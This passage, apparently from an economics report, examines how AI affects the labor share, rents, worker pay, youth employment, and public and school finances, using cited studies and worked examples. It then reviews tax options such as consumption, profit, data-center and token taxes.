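The first row's earlier figure comes from the New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), the second row's from Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026), and the last two rows' from DiSalvo and York. They describe the labor share as having made a round trip, since it is close to where it was in the late 1940s. That fairly corrects the claim that owners now take half of all income. But in the last row, which comes from the same accounts, the owners' share has grown by a third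 since 2000.

Leaving out the cost of replacing equipment will matter more as AI spreads. If companies have to replace expensive chips every few years, workers' share of gross income will fall even if the chips' owners end up no richer. The net figures therefore better show who is gaining.

### Why the labor share fell

Economists disagree about the causes. The New York Fed says researchers often attribute the decline since 2000 to new technology, the growth of a few very successful firms, and higher markups over cost. S&P Global (2026) adds globalization and quotes an economist at Navy Federal, a credit union, who thinks AI spending has tilted income toward shareholders. Lincicome (2026), in *Capitalists of the World Aren’t Uniting Against Workers*, mainly blames government policy. Jared Bernstein, an economist who advised President Biden, emphasizes workers' weak bargaining power in *What's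 Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* and notes that prices have recently risen faster than wages.

Part of the decline comes from tax law. Since a reform in 1986, many owners of medical practices, law firms and similar businesses have found it cheaper to take their earnings as business profit, on which they pay personal income tax, than as salary. The statistics then count less of their income as pay, even though their work is the same. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the corporate labor share would have fallen by one-third less between 1978 and 2017 if businesses had kept their old legal form. The measured fall was five percentage points, so the real one was a little under three and a half.

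AI probably explains only a small part of the shift in income from workers to owners so far. According to DiSalvo and York, the largest jump in the owners' share since 2000 came in 2020 and 2021, before the release of today's AI tools. The New York Fed found that the labor share fell by 1.6 percentage points after the pandemic, much as it had in recoveries before 2000. It also found that almost all of the fall between 2019 and 2024 happened within industries, so the growth of industries that employ few people, such as data centers, can't explain it. Haver Analytics, a data company, examined the labor share, excluding taxes on production, through early 2026 and wrote that the large fall many people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet."

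### The case that the labor share will hold

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy group in Washington, goes further and predicts that AI won't cause such a fall. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, Long (2026) writes for ITIF that the labor share stayed mostly between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, through the arrival of computers and the internet. New technology has repeatedly moved workers into other jobs, including jobs it created, and Long expects AI to do the same.

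The history is a reasonable starting point, but the support it provides is weaker than it seems. The series ends in 2023, when few businesses used generative AI, and its last value, 57 percent, is at the bottom of the range.

Long also calculates that the labor share would have to fall from 57 to about 52 percent in a single year before tax revenue fell. Workers could do badly with a much smaller drop. In Long's example, the economy grows by a little over 4 percent that year. If the labor share fell to 54.7 percent, workers would get none of that growth, but tax revenue would still rise.

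In *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income* (2026), Long responds to the newer figures. Wages and salaries grew by 68 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while after-tax corporate profits grew by 113 percent. Long argues that shareholders received little of this profit growth because dividends and interest grew by only 52 percent. Most of the growth was in profits that companies kept, which rose by 168 percent. Long describes these as money for reinvestment.

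But profits that a company keeps still belong to its shareholders, whose shares become more valuable. The national accounts also don't count share buybacks as dividends, although buybacks pay shareholders cash. Xinhua reports that Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in one quarter. Its dividend of 25 cents a share accounts for only about $6 billion of that, so nearly all of the rest must have been buybacks. Long's profit figures therefore support the opposite conclusion, that owners' income grew faster than workers' pay.

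Figures for the past year also support this case. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that in businesses outside farming, output per hour rose by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while hourly pay rose by only 0.7 percent after inflation. Among corporations outside finance, output per hour rose by 5 percent and profit per unit of output by 18.7 percent. One year of data is not enough to settle the question, and the effect of AI can't be separated from other causes of higher productivity in these figures.

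The return on capital hints at which of the two arguments fits better. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) finds that better and more plentiful equipment added about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour after 2022, up from 0.3 in the 2010s. If capital and labor were still poor substitutes and nothing else had changed, the extra equipment should have lowered the return on capital and raised the labor share. Yet the labor share fell, and returns have been unusually high since the pandemic, according to the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, quoted in Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). Market power would explain both facts. So would the automation of new tasks, which can raise the demand for equipment faster than companies can install it. But the high returns predate the AI boom,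 so AI can't have started them.

### How to tell whether the rents will last

High profits early in a boom don't show who will win in the end, so the useful evidence will be profit margins after new suppliers offer something just as good.

Suppose a chip maker facing strong competition would have a gross margin of 50 percent. Nvidia's margin is about 25 points higher. If that advantage shrank by 20 percent a year, as in Nordhaus's model, about half would be gone in three years, and the margin would be about 63 percent. If Nvidia's margin were still near 75 percent in late 2029, with other companies selling comparable chips in large numbers, that would be strong evidence of a lasting rent.

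secwatch.observer reports that Nvidia expects a margin of 71 to 72 percent next quarter, but a rise in its own costs could explain a drop of that size. Nvidia has also raised its commitments to buy supplies from $279 billion to $390 billion. If those orders leave too little factory capacity for rivals, its margin could stay high simply because nobody has been able to enter.

Model developers already have many rivals. The question is whether companies such as Anthropic can pay for their training and computing commitments out of revenue while free models trail theirs by only a few months. For data-center owners, the question is whether chip rents stay high after the facilities now under construction open. The test for adopters is the same as for the tax offices. If every office in town has the software and the price of a tax return still hasn't fallen, the offices' owners are keeping the gain.

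## What workers receive

The owner of a tax office does not have to share the gain from new software with the preparers. If other offices pay $40,000 for the same work, the owner can keep paying $40,000. Workers get part of the gain only when an employer has a reason to pay more, and AI can also leave them worse off.

Pay can rise through *rent-sharing*, in which an employer that becomes more profitable pays its staff more than they could earn elsewhere, usually because losing them would be expensive. It can also rise when demand grows for the work that still needs people. In the earlier example, software let three preparers do the work of four, or about 333 returns each. If lower prices raised the number of customers to 1,333, the office would need a fourth preparer again. Beyond that, it would have to expand, and offices competing for preparers would bid up their pay. People whose jobs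 AI hardly changes can also gain, since their employers have to match what others pay (the Baumol effect).

Pay can fall when AI makes a scarce skill common. An experienced tax preparer earns extra because few people can handle a complicated return. If software lets a beginner handle one, the beginner may earn more, but the experienced preparer's extra pay shrinks. Other workers lose their jobs or never get hired.

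### Rent-sharing before AI

Some of the best evidence on rent-sharing comes from patents, which give a firm a sudden advantage over its rivals. In *Who Profits from Patents?* (2019), Kline, Petkova and colleagues linked American patent applications to the tax records of firms and their workers. They compared first-time applicants whose applications the patent office initially allowed with those whose applications it initially rejected. The firms worked in the same technical fields, applied in the same year and had followed similar trends before the decision, so later differences were probably due to the patent. The median firm had 17 employees.

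Patents of low expected value had no detectable effect. Among the most valuable fifth, a patent allowance raised combined wages and profits by about $12,400 per employee per year and average pay by about $3,700, so workers received roughly 30 cents of each extra dollar. Preparers at the tax office received a similar share, 34 cents, as combined wages and profit rose from $47,500 to about $56,300 per preparer and pay rose by $3,000.

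The raises went mainly to employees who were with the firm when it applied and who stayed. They earned about $7,800 more a year, or 61 cents for each extra dollar per employee. Leaving out the inventors lowers that to 48 cents. Men gained more than women, and the largest gains went to company officers and people in the top half of the firm's pay range. Starting pay for new employees didn't detectably change.

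Kline and colleagues explain this by the cost of replacing employees. They estimate that replacing an experienced employee cost these firms about a year of a new hire's pay, and that experienced employees received extra pay equal to about 73 percent of that cost. The groups that got the largest raises also became the most likely to stay, as would be expected if employers were paying to keep them.

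Workers may find it harder to share in the gains from AI than in the gains from patents. A patent stops competitors from copying an invention, but a tax preparation firm's competitors can buy the same AI software, so competition may eliminate the extra profit before workers can negotiate for a share. AI that helps a newcomer do a veteran's job also makes the veteran cheaper to replace. An employee who knows how to make the AI work with one firm's clients and records, however, could become more expensive to replace.

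### Why automation targets jobs that pay rents

A worker's rent also gives the employer a reason to automate the job. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) traces such rents to bargaining, licensing rules, custom, or employers paying extra to encourage hard work. Extra pay for rare skills or dangerous work is not a rent in this sense.

An employer thinking about automation compares the cost of the machine with the whole wage, rent included. But the economy gives up nothing by losing the rent, which only moves money from one person to another. What it gives up by using a person in this job is whatever that person could produce in another one. Take the preparer who earns $40,000 and could earn $36,000 elsewhere:

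| Yearly cost of a machine that does the job | Owner saves | Preparer loses | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| $36,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| $38,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | −$2,000 |

Automation is profitable but wasteful whenever

w < c < μw

where w is the worker's pay elsewhere, c is the cost of the machine and μ is actual pay divided by pay elsewhere. Here μ is 1.11. The office's surplus account would still record a gain of $2,000 in the last row, because it values the freed year of work at $40,000 when the preparer's next job will produce only $36,000.

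Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for this pattern in American data from 1980 to 2016. Within the groups of workers most exposed to automation, pay fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where one would expect jobs with large rents. They also estimated rents directly from pay differences between similar workers in different industries, the pay people lost after layoffs, and how rarely people quit. On average, the jobs people lost to automation had paid about 35 percent more than those workers could earn elsewhere, so μ was about 1.35. Lost rents accounted for one-fifth of the relative fall in the exposed groups' pay.

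Automation's cost savings raised productivity by about 3 percent over the 36 years, but wasteful automation of high-rent jobs cancelled an estimated 60 to 90 percent of that gain.

These figures assume that rents are rigid. If the preparer could offer to stay for $37,500, the owner would have no reason to buy a $38,000 machine, and nothing would be wasted. The preparer would still lose $2,500 of the $4,000 rent, so workers lose either way. The data also end before generative AI and mostly cover machines and office software that replaced people without degrees. The argument should still apply to AI wherever employers pay people more than they could earn elsewhere and can't easily lower that pay.

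### Danish chatbot users

The most careful evidence on AI and individual pay comes from Denmark. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. They matched the answers to monthly government records of earnings and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Users earned 4 to 9 percent more than non-users, but the earlier records show that they already did so before the release.

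Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* that users saved an average of 2.8 percent of their working hours, and that 3 to 7 percent of this gain passed into earnings. For someone earning $40,000, the saved time is worth about $1,120 a year and the raise is between $34 and $78. If workers received 30 cents of each dollar gained, as in the patent study, the raise would be $336.

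The payroll comparison alone can't exclude the higher figure, because it only rules out average effects on earnings above 1 percent, or $400 in this example. The updated version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026), follows earnings and hours through December 2024 and rules out effects above 2 percent. With average time savings of 3 percent, up to two-thirds of the gain could still have reached workers' pay.

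Any effect on pay should be larger among the heaviest users. Some people reported saving over an hour a day. For someone who uses a chatbot every day, that is at least an eighth of an eight-hour shift, and a 30 percent pass-through would raise pay by nearly 4 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard found no pay gain in this group either, though estimates for small groups are less precise. In addition, 97.7 percent of users said chatbots hadn't affected their earnings.

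Teachers' earnings didn't detectably change. They reported saving only 0.7 percent of their hours, and central agreements set pay for nearly all teachers covered by collective bargaining, so they had small gains and few ways to turn them into higher pay. But fixed pay scales can't be the whole explanation, because Danish software developers, who negotiate their own pay and reported saving 5.6 percent of their hours, didn't get a detectable raise either.

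Employers may see no reason to reward people for using a tool that anyone can learn to use, and some workers probably overestimate how much time they save. Workers may also be taking their gain in a form other than money.

Some chatbot users moved into better-paid occupations, especially IT support and office work. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. That gap is too large to attribute to AI, because people often change occupation to earn more. The pattern is consistent with experiments in which chatbots help beginners most, and it may be an early sign that scarce skills are becoming more common. So far, too few people have switched to change average earnings.

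### American workers in exposed jobs

*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) reached a much more favorable conclusion about pay in the United States. After ChatGPT's release, weekly earnings in exposed occupations rose by $89 more, in 2010 dollars, than in comparable but less exposed ones, while unemployment barely changed. The study used the government's monthly household survey from 2010 to August 2025. It counted an occupation as exposed if an above-median share of its tasks appeared in people's conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and compared each exposed occupation with a weighted mix of less exposed ones that had followed the same path before ChatGPT.

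A change in how the survey records high earnings can raise an occupation's measured average pay even if nobody got a raise. To protect privacy, the survey doesn't publish very high earnings. Until April 2024 it recorded anyone earning more than $2,884 a week, or about $150,000 a year, as earning $2,884. Since then it has used the average for the top 3 percent of earners, which is higher. If one in 20 people in an occupation was at the old ceiling and the new figure is $2,000 a week higher, the occupation's average rises by $100 a week.

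The new rule affects exposed occupations more because they pay more, and their earnings rose most sharply in 2024 and 2025. Chen and colleagues mention the rule but don't describe correcting for it. Even without a correction, average earnings rose $105 in the more exposed half of occupations and about $60 in the rest, a gap of about $45, which is smaller than $89. Some of the estimated gain may be real, but this is weak evidence that AI has raised pay.

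The evidence on young workers is less encouraging. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

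Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them. Young workers' departures from these jobs fell at least as much as their departures from other jobs. Base pay hardly moved. Employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand whole tasks to AI. Where people use AI more as a helper, employment was flat or rising, particularly for experienced workers.

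It is uncertain how much of this AI caused. The gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to 9 after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. That adjustment might remove a difference that AI didn't cause, or it might remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at what people learn from textbooks. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, calls the patterns descriptive and says it isn't yet clear whether AI is the cause.

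*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises another doubt, arguing that the decline in these jobs began too early for chatbots to have started it. But it also reports that the average risk of unemployment was 87 percent higher after ChatGPT's release in computer and mathematical occupations, and 5 percent higher in construction. Something else may have started the decline, and AI may have made it worse.

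The main pattern also appears in a different dataset, but the workers losing out are different. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025, revised November 2026) uses the government's household survey through June 2026. It scores, on a 100-point scale, how much of each occupation's work AI could do at successive stages, from before chatbots to today's agents. For each 12-point rise in the score, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent. The decline was mainly among young people without degrees, and was greater in office and customer service work than in programming. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations.

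### How the findings fit together

The three main results can all be true because they concern different people. The Danish study compares chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation. Chen and colleagues compare the average pay of workers in different occupations, and the payroll study counts how many young people have jobs.

If AI raised pay for everyone in an occupation, including people who never use it, the raise would show up in the American comparison of occupations but not in the Danish comparison of users and non-users. There is little sign of such a raise in Denmark, where the 11 occupations' combined share of national earnings held steady at one-fifth. The $89 is probably in part an artifact of how the survey records high pay, though American employers may instead have been more generous than Danish ones.

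Unemployment can also stay flat while young people miss out on jobs, because the survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. Someone who would have become a customer service agent but never got hired doesn't count as an unemployed customer service agent.

Hiring fewer beginners raises average pay a little, even if nobody gets a raise. Suppose an occupation has 10 young workers earning $800 a week and 90 older ones earning $1,500, for an average of $1,430. If employers hire two fewer young people, the average rises to about $1,443. That $13 increase is in the same direction as the American result but far too small to explain it.

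The evidence suggests that people who already had jobs in exposed occupations have mostly kept them at about the same pay, while people trying to enter those occupations have done worse. The patent study found a similar pattern, in which established employees got raises and new ones got none. A surplus account would leave out the loss to people the office never hired, because they have no salary there in either year.

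The Danish data give some reason to doubt that AI adoption itself is responsible. Young people's employment fell in several exposed Danish occupations too, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of jobs. Employers might have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, which this comparison wouldn't detect. The Danish records also end in 2024, before AI agents were widely used. Dominski and colleagues found a decline of 3 to 5 percent over three-year periods ending in 2025 and about 8 percent over those ending in 2026, so the Danish result may be out of date.

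### Gains that payrolls miss

A lighter workload doesn't show up in payroll data. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers may accept unchanged pay in return for easier or more interesting work. One in five Danish users said that chatbots had made their jobs more satisfying.

Workers could gain more from keeping a little of the saved time than from the raise. In the example of a $40,000 salary, the saved time was worth $1,120 a year, and at most $78 of that reached the worker's pay. Keeping a tenth of the time, by taking longer breaks or leaving earlier, would be worth $112 if free time is valued at the hourly wage.

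Of the Danish users who saved time with AI, only 7 percent said they used it for breaks and 6 percent for leisure. About 85 percent said they put it into other tasks, and 29 percent into more of the same task. People could choose more than one answer, so these are shares of people, not hours. Someone who spends 50 saved minutes on email and 10 on coffee might mention only the email, and employees have a reason not to report slacking, even in a confidential survey. The figures suggest that most people spend at least some of the saved time working, but don't show how much of it employers get.

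AI can also leave workers worse off in ways that pay and hours don't reflect. It gives some workers extra tasks, such as checking its output. Among Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot for work, 10 percent reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. These teachers' jobs got harder, but their pay and contracted hours stayed the same.

These hidden gains and losses matter most in salaried public jobs. When an hourly worker finishes early and goes home, the employer saves the wages, but a salaried worker who does the same costs as much as before. The owner of a private firm who notices the spare time can profit by adding clients or cutting a position, and competitors that do so put pressure on owners that don't. A public office has no such owner and usually no competitor. Its pay scale typically rewards years of service and qualifications,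 so a more productive employee doesn't earn more either, unless a union has bargained for a share of the savings.

Suppose a school counselor saves two hours a week on recommendation letters. If the counselor spends that time with students, the students gain. If the principal fills it with paperwork that someone else used to do, the district may eventually need fewer hours from office staff, and taxpayers could gain. If the counselor no longer has to write letters at home on Sunday evenings, the counselor gains. In all three cases, the counselor's salary and the district's budget stay the same until someone changes the staffing plan.

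## What reaches public budgets, and proposals to raise it

AI can change a district's budget even if nobody in the district uses it. When private firms become more productive, incomes rise and governments collect more tax. But the same gains can make schools more expensive to run, because districts compete with those firms for workers.

### Taxes on wages and on profits

How much tax a gain brings in depends on who receives the gain. A gain that reaches customers as a lower price isn't income to anyone. When the tax office cut its price from $200 to $185, its customers owed no tax on the $15 they saved, though they may have paid sales tax when they spent it. Wages and profits are both income, but the United States taxes wages more heavily.

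The main estimates here come from *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). The paper uses an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent for the richest fifth of households and 15 percent for new income from capital. If $100 moves from the wages of a household in that top fifth to profits, the government collects $15 instead of $25.90, a loss of $10.90. At the average rate for all households, 20.6 percent, the loss is $5.60. Many low-wage workers pay no more than the capital rate, so no revenue is lost when their wages become profits.

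Dynan and colleagues based the 15 percent on the tax rates for two kinds of profit. Investments that earn just enough to be worth making face a federal rate of about 10 percent. Profits above that level face the 21 percent corporate tax, and shareholders then pay roughly 9 percent on what remains, for a combined rate of 28 percent. They assumed that AI's profits would be split evenly between the two kinds, for an average rate of 19 percent, and subtracted four points for evasion.

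The official rates look much higher. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* lists a top income tax rate of 37 percent on wages, against 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term investment gains. A dollar of profit that faced both the corporate and investment taxes in full would lose almost 40 cents. Capital is taxed more lightly than that because companies deduct the cost of equipment quickly, shareholders can wait years to sell, heirs owe no income tax on gains from before they inherited, and retirement accounts and endowments own much of the stock.

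Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, cites estimates with a larger gap, in which labor is taxed at 25 percent and equipment and software at about 5 percent. At those rates, the $100 shift would cost the government about $20.

A shift toward profits doesn't have to reduce tax revenue, because total income may be growing. In an earlier example, national income doubled from $100 to $200 while the workers' part rose from $60 to $80 and the owners' from $40 to $120. If workers' income is taxed at 25.9 percent and owners' at 15 percent, revenue would rise 80 percent, from $21.54 to $38.72, but would be a smaller share of national income. The shift matters because about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from labor, according to the Brookings Institution article *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026).

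### The Baumol effect

The Baumol effect is named after the economist William Baumol. Suppose a factory worker makes four lamps an hour, the lamps sell for $10 each, and all the money goes to wages. The worker earns $40 an hour. A teacher also earns $40 an hour, since otherwise people would leave one job for the other. An hour's lesson therefore costs $40, the price of four lamps.

Better machines then let the worker make eight lamps an hour, and factory pay rises to $80. The school has to pay $80 as well or lose its teachers. A lesson still takes one hour of a teacher's time, so it now costs $80, or eight lamps. If w is hourly pay and a is the number of lamps a worker makes in an hour, a lamp costs w/a and a lesson costs w, so

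cost of a lesson ÷ cost of a lamp = w ÷ (w/a) = a

The price of a lesson, measured in lamps, doesn't depend on the level of pay. If the factory had cut the price of a lamp to $5 and left wages at $40, a lesson's price would still have risen from four lamps to eight.

The town can still afford its lessons. Suppose it has 100 workers, ten of them teachers, and the government taxes wages at 25.9 percent and profits at 15 percent. The table shows one hour's work before the new machines, and then after them if the whole gain goes to wages or to profits. The price of a lamp stays at $10.

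| | Before | Gain goes to wages | Gain goes to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | $4,000 | $8,000 | $7,600 |
| Tax revenue | $1,036 | $2,072 | $1,576 |
| Cost of ten lessons | $400 | $800 | $400 |
| Teachers that all the revenue could pay for | 26 | 26 | 39 |

If wages double, the same tax rate still pays for the same number of teachers, but the bill in dollars doubles too. A school board that can't raise its levy that fast has to cut lessons even though the town is twice as rich.

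When the gain goes to profits, the government collects less but could hire more teachers, because their pay hasn't risen. So the worries about the tax base and rising costs partly offset each other. A government gets the benefit in the last column only if it taxes profits, and school districts generally don't. The example also leaves out what the government would have to spend on people who lost their jobs.

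Recent American figures look more like the last column, since hourly pay has risen much more slowly than output per hour. If wages catch up, raises for the remaining staff may use up whatever a district saves on labor with AI.

### Forecasts for the federal budget

In July 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale, a research center, modeled how AI would affect federal revenue. Axios reports that slow AI growth would barely change revenue in 2030. With rapid growth, the economy would expand by 3.3 percent a year while the labor share fell, and the government would collect an extra $216 billion in 2030. That is about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for Congress, expects that year.

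The CBO forecasts that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2026 to 175 percent over 30 years. Dynan and colleagues calculated how four versions of an AI boom would change that forecast if Congress did nothing. They don't say how likely each version is.

| | Extra productivity growth a year | Workers who lose their place | Who receives the gain | Extra GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years |
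|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 16% | 136% of GDP |
| 2 | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 16% | 126% |
| 3 | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | 16% | 126% |
| 4 | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 35% | 126% |

Debt falls further in the second scenario than in the first because richer households pay higher tax rates. Debt in the third scenario is the same as in the second, partly because Dynan and colleagues don't estimate the extra spending on people without jobs and assume that the people still working make up for the lost labor.

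The fourth scenario has twice the extra growth of the second but no less debt, because all of the gain goes to lightly taxed capital. If the gain were divided between wages and profits in the richest fifth, debt would end up at 81 percent of GDP, lower than today. In this model, the division of income between wages and profits changes federal debt by 45 percent of GDP.

These forecasts may be too hopeful about spending. In the first scenario, debt falls by 39 points. Only two of those come from higher revenue as a share of GDP, while 30 come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, pensions for people who have already retired rise with prices rather than wages, and the programs that Congress funds year by year shrink from 6.1 to 4.5 percent of GDP.

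But many of those programs pay for people's work, which gets more expensive as wages rise elsewhere. Dynan and colleagues call the improvement partly illusory if Congress keeps such spending growing in line with the economy, as it has for decades. If spending growth did not slow at all, debt would fall by only about nine percentage points.

Two other forecasts also find that rising costs would offset much of the gain. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) estimates that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the yearly deficit from about 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent. Longer lives, support for people out of work, lower taxes on capital, higher interest rates and an AI arms race could cancel more than half of that reduction. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner predicts larger deficits, mainly because higher incomes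 would raise both the price of health care and demand for it.

### How much could reach a school district

American public schools get roughly 45 percent of their money from local sources, about the same from their state, and about a tenth from the federal government. Most of the local money is property tax, and most of the state money comes from income and sales taxes. The mix varies widely by state. Hawaii's state government pays for nearly everything, while local taxpayers in New Hampshire pay more than half.

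Schools could easily get none of a federal revenue gain. Federal money reaches them mainly as grants for particular purposes, such as teaching disabled children or children from poor families, and no rule gives them a share of federal revenue. The Yale lab's extra $216 billion would also go into a budget that is $2.2 trillion short. Schools receive roughly 1 cent of each dollar the federal government spends. If Congress gave them the same share of the new money, they would get about $2 billion, or about $45 a pupil.

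State revenue gains are more likely to reach schools. States have to keep their operating budgets close to balance, so they can't just use extra revenue to borrow less, and schools are one of their largest expenses. Most states also tax investment gains at about the same rates as wages. But a state mostly taxes the investment income of its own residents. If AI saves an Ohio employer $1 million in wages and the shareholders live in California, Ohio loses income tax on the wages and gets little from the profit.

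Property tax revenue doesn't rise and fall directly with incomes. A district's revenue rises when its board or voters raise the levy, and many states limit how quickly they can do that. A few districts will collect a lot of tax from new data centers. Most will have to compete with private-sector wages for staff, without automatically getting a share of the tax revenue from private profits.

### Taxing what people buy

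AI companies currently contribute little to public budgets. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a list of options from Vanderbilt University, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are profitable but received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Some of that tax is only delayed, because a company that deducts the whole cost of a chip in its first year can't deduct it again later.

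Korinek and Lockwood want governments to rely less on taxing labor and more on taxing consumption, including what people spend on chatbots, robot deliveries and other automated services. They reason that people will keep buying things even if fewer earn wages, and that a tax on purchases doesn't discourage anyone from building a data center. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's economic advisory council, though Anthropic had no say in the article.

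They would tax only the final customer. If a 10 percent tax also applied to business purchases, the tax office would owe $1,600 on its $16,000 of software and add some of it to the price of a return. Its customers would then pay sales tax on a price that already included tax. Exempting businesses avoids this but leaves much of the spending on AI untaxed.

Taxes on consumption usually take a larger share of income from poorer households, which spend nearly everything they earn. Korinek and Lockwood answer that a government can tax each household on its income minus its savings, at rates that rise with the result, or use the revenue to help people who have lost out. The first option would be a big change to the American tax system, and it would tax the owners of AI companies on their gains only when they spent them, which could take decades.

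Sales taxes have an advantage for schools because states already run them. A state could extend its sales tax to AI subscriptions without waiting for Congress, and the revenue would go to the state government, which pays almost half of the schools' bills.

### Taxing profits

Korinek and Lockwood also favor a corporate tax that exempts a normal return on investment and takes a share of any return above it, since a tax on such rent needn't drive anyone out of business. They admit that normal returns and rent are hard to tell apart.

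Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a worldwide tax with higher rates for the most profitable companies, so that they can't avoid it by moving to another country. Most governments would have to agree to the tax. *What Federal Tax Policy Can Do About AI* (2026), by the Washington research group ITEP, includes higher federal taxes on large corporations and wealthy investors among its options.

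Michel objects that such taxes would raise too little. He argues that taxing AI at 100 percent wouldn't cover the federal deficit even if nobody changed their behavior, and that a rate anywhere near that would send development abroad. Closing the whole deficit is a very demanding test, but the amounts are modest. If Nvidia's net income stayed at $65.3 billion a quarter, as in the latest one, an additional 10 percent tax on it would raise about $26 billion a year, a little over 1 percent of the deficit expected in 2030.

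ITIF (2026) expects labor's share of income to hold steady, so it doubts that Congress needs to change the tax base. It would rather the government help firms adopt AI and help workers retrain.

### When a profit tax isn't enough

Even a tax that took almost all of an AI company's profit might not pay for the harm to workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) shows this with a model in which one company makes all the AI. Some workers in the model, such as customer service agents, do work that AI can do equally well. Others, such as machine-learning engineers, can build AI or use their skills elsewhere.

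No employer will pay an agent more than the price of AI that does the same work. As AI improves, its price falls and so does every agent's pay, even for those who never lose a task to AI. The engineers' pay rises because more employers want them.

Jackson and Kanik then ask whether the company's profit could restore the agents' old pay. Profit is the margin on each unit of AI multiplied by the number of units sold, and both are tiny when AI has only just become good enough to compete. If AI's lead over the agents doubles from there, the margin and the sales each roughly double, so profit roughly quadruples while the agents' loss only doubles. Profit therefore eventually catches up with the loss.

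In their numerical example, that happens when AI is about 5.9 times as productive as it was when employers first found it worth using. Solving the model with the same numbers gives these results for every $100 the agents used to earn:

| AI productivity, compared with when employers first use it | Pay the agents lose | The AI company's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | $10 | $2 |
| 2 times | $16 | $6 |
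| 3 times | $25 | $15 |
| 6 times | $39 | $39 |
| 8 times | $44 | $53 |

Until then, the government has to get the rest from other sources. In the model, a tax on the engineers could cover the whole loss at any stage, since total wages rise throughout. Jackson and Kanik say the same reasoning applies to anything scarce that goes into AI, including computing equipment, land and energy. This fits the present market fairly well. Chip makers are collecting large profits and model developers aren't, so a tax on developers alone would raise almost nothing.

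If the government capped the price of AI or competitors drove it down, there would be no monopoly profit to tax, but the economy would produce more. Jackson and Kanik find that, with the right taxes on the winners, every group of workers would be better off than under a monopoly.

The model makes compensation look easier than it would be in practice. In the model, everyone works the same hours however high the tax, so taxing the engineers does not reduce output. The agents always find other work, though at lower pay, so the government never has to support anyone without a job.

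### Taxing chips, data centers and tokens

A government can also tax the things AI runs on. Such a tax doesn't depend on profits, which companies can move or postpone. Dynan and colleagues add that some supporters want to slow AI down to give society time to adjust.

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, proposed a federal tax on data centers in August 2026. His proposal would also bar data centers from some existing tax breaks, including one for investing in poor areas (Becker, 2026, *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*). A House bill would instead tax AI tokens and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

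Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing computing equipment, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Nearly every use of AI needs computing power, so the tax would raise costs for the firms whose productivity is supposed to provide the new revenue. Korinek and Lockwood accept a tax on AI tokens if only consumers pay it.

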